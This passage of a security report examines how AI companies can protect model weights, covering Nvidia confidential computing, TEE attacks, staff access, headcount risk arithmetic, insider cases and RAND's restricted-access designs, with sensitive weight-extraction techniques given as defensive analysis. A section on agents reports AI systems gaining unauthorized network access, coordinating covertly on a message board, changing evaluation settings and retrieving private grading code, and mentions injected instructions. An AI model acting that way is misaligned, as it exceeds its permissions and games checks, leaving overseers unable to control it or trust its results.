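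The protected area also has to be large enough for the model. At first, researchers could use only one H100 at a time in confidential mode, which gave them 80 GB of memory. Nvidia later added a mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers that gives all the GPUs and the four switches connecting them to one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves the links between them unencrypted. Blackwell servers can encrypt those links. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, slightly too little for Kimi K3, while eight B300s have about 2.3 TB. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one protected domain, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. If a model spans several racks, the company running it has to protect the network between them separately, because confidential computing doesn't encrypt it.

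Larger domains also depend on more equipment. On B300 servers, the host runs the software that controls the switches between GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that attestation doesn't cover this software or the routes it sets up. A customer can check the GPUs but has to trust the operator's account of how they are connected.

### Whether Nvidia encrypts high-bandwidth memory

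Published accounts disagree about whether the confidential mode encrypts HBM or only restricts access to it. The difference matters if someone can read the memory physically.

The H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since Nvidia relied on the chip's packaging to keep common probing tools out. The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that the B100 adds HBM encryption, but its researchers couldn't get access to one in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also states that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but it measures speed and explicitly doesn't audit security. Its list of what the mode encrypts includes the PCIe link, the command channel and NVLink, but not HBM.

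Yin and Wang describe GPU memory as "firewalled, not encrypted". Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also say that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stays unencrypted. Yin and Wang's measurements on a B300 are consistent with this. A chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on data already in GPU memory took only 0.1% longer in confidential mode. This doesn't prove that the memory is unencrypted, because a good hardware encryption engine might be nearly as fast, and a separate memory test ran 9% slower. Yin and Wang rely for the chip's design on Gu and colleagues, who tested only the H100.

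The claim that all Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory traffic may come from a statement about one card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. Nvidia states in its release notes that this card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The card's GDDR7 chips are mounted outside the processor's package, where a probe can reach the wiring more easily. Data in HBM on the B200 and B300 is very probably in plaintext, as it is on the H100.

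### What confidential computing costs

Estimates of how much confidential computing slows a model down range from about 1% to more than 100%. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance. Its own measurements for a B300 server show throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. Jain and colleagues cite 10 to 20% extra latency, based on two earlier studies, as a reason why most inference still runs without protection. Newer tests show an even wider range:

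| Test | Hardware and software | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, tuned software | 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30–40% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, mostly standard software | 1–28% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300, tuned software | from about 1% longer per token |
| Verma and Drean | B300, standard software | about 30% to 118% longer per token |
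| Asad and Grunseid | B200, training | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200, training | 18–32% lower throughput |

In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic runs at essentially normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication, mainly between the CPU and the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode cut the speed of bulk transfers from 55 to 11 GB per second. This slows model loading but hardly matters afterwards, because only a few kilobytes cross the link for each token.

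While the model is running, the slowdown from confidential mode depends more on the number of messages between the CPU and GPU than on their size. The CPU directs the GPU by launching small programs called kernels, often hundreds for each token. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance so that the GPU could replay it after a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

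Copying each finished token back to the CPU causes another delay. Normally the CPU prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the copy can block the program that schedules the work, leaving the GPU idle. Tuned software runs the copy on a separate thread so the scheduler can continue. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test just by changing a setting.

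The slowdown also depends on how busy the server is. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with standard software. A single short request took 118% longer per token, but 32 simultaneous long requests took 49% longer per token, because the fixed delays were spread over more work. Splitting a model across more GPUs increases the slowdown, since each exchange between them adds 10 to 15 microseconds.

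The percentage loss can be larger on faster chips. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, because the computation sped up while the delays stayed about the same. Future hardware that encrypts data at the edge of the chip should remove much of the need to pass data through the staging area.

Most of these researchers work for companies that offer confidential computing, which gives them a reason to present it favourably, yet they report much larger losses than Nvidia does when the software isn't tuned. A frontier AI company has busy servers and engineers who can tune its software, so it should expect to lose a few per cent of its inference capacity. That is expensive for a company with a huge fleet of GPUs, but it is a weak reason to leave the weights of its best model unprotected. The cost of using confidential computing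 for training is harder to justify, since even the tuned B200 system lost at least 10%.

### Testing current products against RAND's conditions

RAND's 2024 report sets three conditions for protecting weights with a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware needs physical protection, the keys must stay inside the TEE, and the code that runs there must be audited and able to output only the model's responses. No current product fully meets any of these conditions without further work by the AI company or its cloud provider.

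Recent attacks show why physical protection is necessary. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a server's memory module and its slot. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. By watching for repeats, the researchers could work out secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they took some of these keys from fully updated machines still in trusted status. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

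TEE.fail breaks the evidence that a GPU is running in a protected system, but not the GPU itself. With a stolen signing key, the researchers could pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI software without any TEE. A key management system that accepted the forged report would send the weights' decryption key to a machine where the attacker could read everything.

The attack is cheap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the cost at $1,000 and the time at 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system kernel, which would stop a visitor but not a dishonest host administrator with access to the server room. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media, so protection has to come from locks, guards and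 cameras.

Guarding the company's own data centre may not be enough, though. If the key management system accepts any genuine machine, an attacker could extract a signing key from a server elsewhere and use it to forge reports. The company can reduce this risk by registering its machines individually and refusing keys to all others, so that an attacker would have to tamper with a registered machine.

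RAND's condition about keys also depends on installing updates promptly. Only one processor inside an Nvidia GPU can read the secret that identifies the chip, but the CPU's TEE has had a long series of flaws. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which defeated SEV-SNP's integrity protection using software alone in 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw in AMD's signature checks that let attackers load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, and a key management system can refuse to give keys to machines that haven't installed the updates, but it can't protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

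The condition about code is the hardest to meet. Attestation proves which software a machine loaded, but not that the software is safe. A confidential virtual machine for a large model contains an operating system, Nvidia's driver and a serving program with many components from other developers. If the approved version includes remote login, an administrator can log in and copy the weights even while the hardware protection is fully working. A trojan in a machine-learning library would also pass attestation if the company had approved that version.

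An AI company also can't inspect some of the code. Gu and colleagues found that much of Nvidia's confidential computing software is closed-source, including firmware inside the GPU and the parts of its CUDA software that transfer weights. They couldn't determine whether that transfer was fully protected. A company can audit its own serving program and remove everything that doesn't help answer requests, but it largely has to trust Nvidia's code.

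It also has to repeat the audit whenever the serving software changes, which is often. The staff who approve new versions then become a target, because anyone who gets a malicious version onto the approved list can have the key sent to that version.

AI companies already use confidential inference, though often to keep customers' prompts private. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, runs every model it serves inside a TEE and worked with Meta to measure the overhead of running Llama this way. Llama and the Kimi models in their tests have public weights, so they don't need to be hidden from the operator. These services show that the hardware can run large models. To protect secret weights, a company would need the same hardware plus strict limits on what the approved code can output.

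### Shuffling weights in memory

Because HBM holds the weights in plaintext, Jain and colleagues propose making a stolen copy of its contents harder to use. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and places each one in a continuous stretch of memory. Someone with a raw copy can use that order to work out which numbers belong together. Their system, CloakLM, leaves the weights unencrypted but scatters them in memory.

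CloakLM makes weights harder to steal from memory in three ways. It loads the layers in random order. It moves the 2-megabyte pages that make up each layer to random places in memory, and can repeat this while the model is running. It also fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy memory over that link. The serving software keeps a map of where everything is, so it continues to work as before.

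More than 90% of the memory ranges that Jain and colleagues checked were continuous in the default layout, and CloakLM cut this to under 3%. They then tried to reassemble models from raw memory by testing different arrangements until one gave a known correct answer. They recovered up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in the same time with it. In an imitation of the Hermes attack, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the copy of a simple image classifier from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

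CloakLM added no measurable overhead while the model was running, as long as it didn't move pages too often. Moving them takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but it also slowed loading by 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. If that rate held for a model as large as Kimi K3, loading would take almost half an hour longer.

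Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder and do not promise secrecy. They assume that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, so CloakLM does not protect against a host administrator or cloud operator who controls them. They simulated the PCIe recording in software and tested models with at most 30 billion parameters. They ran all the tests on L40S cards, which they describe as having HBM, though the cards use GDDR6.

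A more serious problem is that the stolen copy may include the record of where each physical page belongs. CloakLM depends on the thief not having this record, and Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read it. But the GPU uses the record too, and stores it in page tables in its own memory. When Zhang and colleagues copied the memory of earlier Nvidia GPUs, they found all the page tables in the copy and could extract them efficiently. A thief who did the same could reassemble the pages of each layer and would then only have to work out the order of the layers. CloakLM may still frustrate someone who gets only part of the memory or a recording of PCIe traffic, but it is much less likely to stop someone with a complete copy.

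## Why many people have access to weights, and what each adds to the risk

Confidential computing can keep a cloud provider's administrators from reading unencrypted weights, but it doesn't stop people who can log in to the protected machine or change the code that runs on it. At an AI company, those people may include many researchers and engineers. Some need the weights to do their jobs, while others need only the model's answers.

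### What each job needs

Staff can have three kinds of access to a model. With read access, they can open or copy the weight files. With code access, they can run programs of their choosing on a machine where the weights are loaded. With query access, they can only send inputs and receive outputs, as a customer does.

Permission to run code on a model's server is nearly as dangerous as permission to read the weight files. A program that runs a model has the weights in its own memory, and standard machine-learning libraries can save them to disk with one command. A researcher who can't open the weight files but can run any program on the server can therefore copy the weights almost as easily.

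Companies divide up the work differently, so this table shows what the tasks technically require and not the rules at any one company.

| Job | Read access | Code access | Is query access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Rarely | Yes, for the main training run | No |
| Fine-tuning | Rarely | For new methods | Nearly, for standard methods |
| Reinforcement learning | Rarely | To change the algorithm | For writing tasks and grading |
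| Interpretability | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely |
| Evaluation | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Performance engineering | For compression | Yes | No, but dummy weights often are |
| Serving | No | To install software | For routine checks |
| Debugging | Occasionally | Often | Sometimes |

Pre-training is the long first stage of training. The training software changes every weight at every step, so the engineers who write and run it almost inevitably have code access. They seldom look at individual weights and mostly watch charts of the model's error. Researchers can test many new ideas on small models, which are cheap to train and hardly worth stealing. The group that needs the largest model can therefore be much smaller than the research department.

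Fine-tuning needs less access when the method is standard. A researcher can supply examples and settings, let an automated service do the training, and then query the result, as customers of some AI companies already do. But a researcher inventing a new method has to change the training code.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People who write the tasks and grading rules only need to see what the model does, while people who work on the algorithm need access to the code. This stage also puts the weights on more machines, because one group of chips often runs the model on the tasks while another trains it, and the training chips have to keep sending updated weights to the first group.

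Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally, and their work is the hardest to do without code access. They record activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token), change some of them and see how the output changes. Some methods analyse the weights directly.

Even a system that gave these researchers only activations could reveal the weights. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list of activations x by a weight matrix W to produce y = Wx. Someone who records x and y for enough different tokens can line them up as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

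W = YX⁻¹

If a layer takes in 8,000 numbers per token, its inputs and outputs for 8,000 sufficiently varied tokens are enough to calculate its weights, apart from rounding errors. For a square weight matrix, those inputs and outputs together contain twice as many numbers as the weights, so copying a whole model this way would involve moving more data than copying its files.

Evaluators mostly ask the model questions and grade its answers, which takes only query access. Some tests need more access, such as finding out whether a thief could remove a model's refusals, which requires an evaluator to try removing them by fine-tuning the model.

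Performance engineers make models faster and cheaper to run. They write low-level code for GPUs, decide how to split a model across chips, and compress its weights. Much of this work can be done just as well with matrices of the same size filled with random numbers, because the time needed to multiply matrices barely depends on their values. Engineers need the real weights to check how much compression has hurt the quality of the answers, or to measure speed when it depends on which sub-networks the model uses.

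Servers load the weights automatically, so no one needs to read them to run the model. But the staff who start, stop and update the servers often have administrator rights, which may let them copy anything in memory, including the weights.

Access rules are hardest to maintain during debugging. If a few servers start producing nonsense, an engineer may want to log in to one of them, inspect its memory and run test programs. Even a routine snapshot of a crashed program's memory can contain weights. Engineers can reproduce many faults with a dummy model, and they can detect a damaged weight file by comparing its hash with the original's. But some faults appear only with the real model at full scale, and the company loses money while the service is down, so a manager may well give the engineers permanent access in case they need it.

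RAND's view that most uses of weights don't require full read access fits this list. A company can give many of these staff restricted interfaces instead. It also has to consider people who never work with weights but could obtain them indirectly, such as administrators who can grant permissions to themselves or others, help-desk workers who can reset a researcher's password, and programmers whose changes to the training or serving software aren't carefully reviewed.

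### How many people have access

Reliable counts of the people with access to a company's weights are hard to find. Companies have a reason to keep the number private, since it would help an attacker judge how easy they are to penetrate. Total headcount is a poor substitute because it includes lawyers and salespeople with no technical access, and leaves out the cloud provider's administrators and anyone at a customer that has its own copy of the weights.

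A published count of people with access also means little unless the company says which kinds of access it included. The people allowed to open the weight files could be a small fraction of those who can run code on the same machines, and a company could truthfully report the smaller number.

Staffing one post around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six once holidays and illness are included. If the training cluster, the storage and key systems, the research machines and the public service each need one such post, they require roughly 20 to 24 people in total, not counting researchers. Automation or accepting slower repairs at night could reduce this number.

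### The arithmetic of headcount

Suppose that each person with access has a yearly chance p of being bribed, coerced or hacked, and that these chances are independent. The chance that one person gets through the year safely is 1 − p. The chance that all N people do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Yearly chance per person | 20 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
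|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The risk also grows over time. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of being compromised each year, the chance that at least one of 100 people is compromised within five years is 39%.

While the total risk is small, it is close to the number of people times the risk each one adds (N × p), so halving the number of people nearly halves it. On long access lists, the same proportional cut helps less, and a company with a thousand people on its list gains little from removing a few unused accounts. If each person adds a yearly risk of 0.1%, cutting the list from 1,000 people to 900 only reduces the total yearly risk from 63% to 59%, while cutting it to 100 reduces the risk to 9.5%.

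Nobody has measured p for staff at AI companies, and the figures in the table are only illustrations. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's research on weights, suggested a much more pessimistic figure in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo argued that no head of an AI company has 50 employees whom they can trust with at least 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The number 50 is part of the example and isn't an estimate of how many people have access anywhere.

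Nevo's point about how little an employer can know is reasonable, since the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and a thief might use bribery, extortion or ideology to recruit an employee. However, 2% is probably too high an estimate of how often employees steal. If it were right, nearly two-thirds of companies with 50 people who have access would have lost their weights, but few if any thefts by a leading company's own staff have become public. Some may have gone unnoticed, and attackers have more reason to try as models become more capable.

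### What the formula leaves out

One flaw in the company's login system, or one malicious update to a program that everybody uses, can expose everyone with access at once, so their chances of being compromised aren't independent. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers put a backdoor into a routine software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 of these for further attack, according to Nevo, and had about 14 months of undetected access.

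The formula can include a shared failure of this kind as a separate yearly chance q:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ᴺ

If q is 2% and p is 0.1%, the risk is 64% when 1,000 people have access and 3.9% when 20 do. Removing more people can't bring the risk below 2%, so a company that already limits access to a few people should probably spend any additional money on securing the shared systems.

Access is also unequal, and attackers target administrators first. If ten administrators each have a 1% chance of being compromised and ordinary researchers each have a 0.1% chance, the ten administrators add as much risk as 100 researchers. A company that counts only the number of people with access might make the mistake of removing access for 50 researchers and leaving the administrators' access unchanged, even though the administrators add twice as much risk as those 50.

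Attackers also adapt, so cutting the number of people with access reduces the risk less than the table suggests. If only 20 people have access, a foreign intelligence service can concentrate on those 20. If that raised each person's chance from 0.1% to 0.5%, the total risk would be 9.5%, the same as for 100 people at the original rate. But the company can also protect 20 people better, with dedicated laptops, thorough background checks and close monitoring, which would be expensive and unpopular for a thousand.

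The formula gives the chance that at least one person is compromised, but the thief still has to find a copy of the weights, read it, move terabytes out of the building or network, and avoid being noticed until the transfer is finished. If only one compromise in ten leads to a successful theft, the yearly risk with 1,000 people, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised, drops from 63% to 9.5%. For an account with only query access, the chance of success is close to zero unless the attacker finds another way in. Restricting what an account can do may reduce the risk as much as removing the account.

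### Stolen accounts

An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets the same access as the employee because the company's systems identify users by their credentials. When an employee logs in, the company's system gives their laptop a session token, a piece of data that proves the login succeeded. Other systems accept the token for hours or days and use it to look up what that employee is allowed to do. Malicious software on the laptop can copy the token, or wait for the employee to log in and then send its own commands from the same machine. Those commands appear to come from the employee when they reach the server that stores the weights.

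Attackers have many ways to get onto a laptop. Nevo described a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets someone control the computer wirelessly, and guessed that employees at any technology company would use one if they found it on a shelf. Nevo also cited research showing that malicious software on a phone can work out a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby keyboard.

An honest employee therefore still adds to p. Background checks and good pay may reduce the chance that someone sells the weights, but they don't protect against a stolen token. Hardware security keys, which employees plug in or tap when they log in, stop most attempts to trick people into giving away a password. They help much less once an attacker controls the laptop.

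An outsider has some disadvantages compared with a real employee. They have to find out where the weights are, perhaps by reading internal documents, and logging in from an unusual place or at an odd hour may set off an alarm. An employee already knows where things are and what normal work looks like, and can walk into the office. Even so, some companies exclude some insiders from their security commitments, which leaves a gap that outsiders can also use.

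### AI agents with staff permissions

AI companies also let AI agents write and run code, and an agent usually acts through its user's account or a separate account with similar permissions. A researcher who starts ten agents may create ten more sessions that can reach the same files, each with credentials that an attacker could steal. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or code that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them.

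Agents can cause trouble without a human attacker. In August 2026, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI about an experimental model that had gained unauthorized access to several computer networks, including that of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

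On July 19, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI's description does not mention weights, but weights are often in use on computers like these, and nobody had decided to give the agents access.

A thousand agents running on the same model tend to have the same weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that works on one may work on most of them. In the headcount formula, they therefore resemble the shared failure q more than a thousand separate employees, and shouldn't simply be added to N. A company should decide what its agents may access as a group. An agent that fixes bugs in a website, for example, doesn't need to inherit its user's access to weights.

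### Leaks and insider cases

In two well-known leaks of model weights, the company had deliberately shared the weights with people outside it. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leak appears to have led to criminal charges.

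Neither leak required anyone to break into Meta or Mistral. Once a company sends weights to another organisation, it has to include that organisation's staff in N, although it hasn't vetted them and can't monitor their machines. The two leaks are therefore good evidence of the danger of sharing copies, but much weaker evidence of how many of a company's own employees might steal one.

The criminal and civil cases against employees mostly concern documents. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*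 (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out part of the conviction on August 20.

The judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network.

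If the judge's description is right, even a disorganised thief could take a lot of confidential material from Google. That doesn't show the same person could have taken the weights of a large model. Ten thousand pages, even at 1 MB each, would come to 10 GB, less than 1% of the size of Kimi K3. In another case, the US Department of Justice has accused engineers of stealing trade secrets from several technology companies. According to the indictment, one of them transferred hundreds of files out of Google, and the FBI described deliberate steps to avoid detection.

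xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. The public dispute has been about trade secrets in general, and weights don't seem to have been at its centre. xAI also sued OpenAI. On June 15, 2026, a federal judge dismissed that second suit without permission to amend it, because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025). The reason for the dismissal concerns OpenAI's conduct and leaves open what the engineer took.

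The most recent case began on September 30, 2026, when OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications.

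OpenAI believes the recorder had been there for about two days. The company then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint also alleges that Alfozan used a workplace software tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents.

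OpenAI said on October 13 that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The company had an interest in reassuring people, and the investigation was still going on, but nothing public contradicts its statement about the weights. A recorder in a meeting room could capture research plans and business strategy. It might also capture remarks about who has access to what, which would help somebody planning a theft.

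It is disputed whether Alfozan was working for a government. Prosecutors claim the Saudi government booked October 12 flights to Riyadh for Alfozan's family, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying. On November 24, the judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and it scheduled a hearing for December 3, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports. No court has decided whether Alfozan is guilty.

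DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The Ding conviction supports that view more strongly because a jury has tested the evidence. Neither case gives a value for p, because public cases leave out thefts that companies never noticed or chose not to report, and they don't show how many employees could have stolen something and didn't.

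## Letting staff use weights without being able to copy them

A company can reduce the risk from employees' accounts without taking people off projects by letting them use the weights but not read them. RAND requires this at SL3, the first level meant to withstand insiders. Nobody, however trusted, gets direct read access to any copy. Staff send their work to a machine that holds the weights, and it sends back results.

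The company also has to know where every copy is, since a thief could take a stray one instead. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that AI companies were working towards keeping all their copies in one access-controlled system but hadn't fully done so.

RAND suggests three ways to restrict access to the weights: allowing only approved functions, limiting output, and using a sealed room. A company can use different restrictions for different kinds of research, as long as every route to the weights has at least one.

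### Approved functions

The company's security team reviews a set of functions, and staff can run only those functions on the machine that holds the weights. Customers already use models this way, and most evaluators need no other access.

Training is harder to arrange because the researcher wants to change the weights. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RAND suggests two functions that divide each training step between the server and the researcher's own machine:

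1. The researcher sends embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The server runs the model on them and returns the results of the final layer.
2. The researcher's machine calculates the loss, a number that measures how bad those results are. It also calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each result were slightly larger.
3. The researcher sends the gradient to the server, which works backwards through the layers and returns the gradient for the original embeddings.

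Working back through the layers, the server can calculate how each weight should change and update it without sending any weights to the researcher. Researchers can then experiment with new training goals and rewards, but they can't redesign a layer or look inside the model, because the code between the embeddings and the final layer is fixed.

A function can leak weights even if it never copies a file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. One call reveals almost nothing, but a program can call the function for every position in turn. At a million calls per second, it would collect all 2.8 trillion weights of a model like Kimi K3 in about 32 days.

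RAND also warns against a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the loss. That seems harmless, since the loss is only one number. But code that calculates a loss often has a good reason to read the weights, because a common training method adds a penalty for large ones:

loss = error + λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. An engineer could replace the error with zero and the penalty with w₁, so that the function returns the first weight, and then repeat this for all the others. In the two-function arrangement, the loss code runs on the researcher's machine, which doesn't hold the weights.

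Two safe functions can also be unsafe together. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, call this a composition attack and note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. Suppose one function returns the average of a layer's n weights, and another sets a chosen weight to zero, as interpretability researchers sometimes do. Neither reveals a weight by itself, but someone who uses both can calculate one, apart from rounding errors:

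weight = n × (average before − average after)

Nevo imagines a company offering its staff perhaps 50 approved functions. Reviewers would then have 1,225 pairs to consider, as well as longer combinations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest allowing only fused kernels, which are programs that bundle many operations into one, after checking that the kernels can't leak data individually or in combination. They admit this may be complicated to build.

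Even the two training functions reveal a lot. If the final layer produces 8,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each, the results for 88 million tokens take up as much space as all the weights of Kimi K3. Nevo thinks the strongest argument that nobody can work out a model's weights from its answers is that the answers contain too little information. That argument is much weaker for a researcher who receives full final-layer results, since a large training project can easily process 88 million tokens. Working out the weights from those results would still be very hard mathematically, and perhaps impossible. RAND would give these functions only to trusted researchers, and a company would be wise to also limit how much data the functions return in total.

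### Any code, but little output

Approved functions don't suit researchers who are inventing a training algorithm, tracking down a strange fault or trying a new way to study the model. For this work, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code next to the weights while limiting how much data can come out. In one example, a server has an input connection for code and data, and an output connection that carries at most 400 KB per hour. The limit applies to all output, so disguising weights as experimental results wouldn't get them out any faster.

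RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, so someone who only wants to look at results doesn't need much output. Charts need more because image files are large, so Nevo suggests sending only the numbers and having the researcher's own computer draw the chart. Companies would have to build tools for this, and RAND notes that without them researchers might use up their output allowance by accident.

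RAND's example allowance is 1 GB per researcher per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One account would need 1,000 months to remove a 1 TB model, but the time falls quickly if accounts work together or the thief needs less than the full files:

| What the thief takes | Size | One account | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete 1 TB model with 16-bit weights | 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months |
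| A 4-bit copy of the same model | 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 5 years | 5 weeks |

RAND recommends assuming that a thief will take only 4 bits per weight. The last row reflects its warning that a quarter of a model made of many sub-networks might still have dangerous abilities. Because thieves may find ways to shrink the files further, RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines the risk of such compression.

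Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who takes over the system that manages their accounts could use all 50 allowances at once.

A limit on total output would prevent that. RAND's example is less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, or less than 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Fifty researchers with allowances of 1 GB a month could take out 600 GB a year, and even one could take out 12 GB. The two examples are therefore incompatible unless the total limit overrides the individual allowances.

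If 50 researchers shared 10 GB a year equally, each would get about 17 MB a month. That is more than twice the roughly 7 MB a person would take in by reading 100 bits per second for a 160-hour working month. By RAND's reasoning, 1 GB is very generous. If the 1% were based on the 4-bit size, each share would fall to about 4 MB, which might well be too little.

A limit on output can also fail because the researcher's code runs on the same machine as the weights, where malicious code can look for flaws in the software. The company therefore needs to enforce the limit with separate equipment that the code can't switch off. The limit also doesn't protect small secrets, such as the 32-byte key for the weight files, so the company has to keep that key out of the code's reach.

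### A sealed room

Some research needs more output than any sensible limit would allow. For such projects, RAND would let engineers run any code and see unlimited results, but only in a sealed room, on computers with no outside network and with USB, Bluetooth and other external connections disabled. Security staff would make sure that nobody brings storage or other electronic devices in or out. This setup suits interpretability work that involves reading large numbers of weights, and debugging that requires closely inspecting a model's memory.

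The room protects weights because people can't carry much information without electronics. Printing a 500-billion-parameter model at one character per 4-bit weight and 3,000 characters per page would take about 167 million pages. But a fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB, and a thief with a hidden camera wouldn't need a working port. A large QR code holds almost 3 KB, so a camera that filmed 30 of them per second from a screen could in principle record the same model in about a month. Showing several codes at once would be faster. RAND acknowledges that it may become harder to ensure that nobody carries in digital technology, and that sealed rooms are expensive and hard to provide for many people.

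The chips that run a large model also take up much more space than an office, so researchers have to go to the data centre or the company has to extend the isolated network to them. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which aims at SL5, would allow an isolated network to connect several data centres and offices over encrypted links if each site meets the same physical standards.

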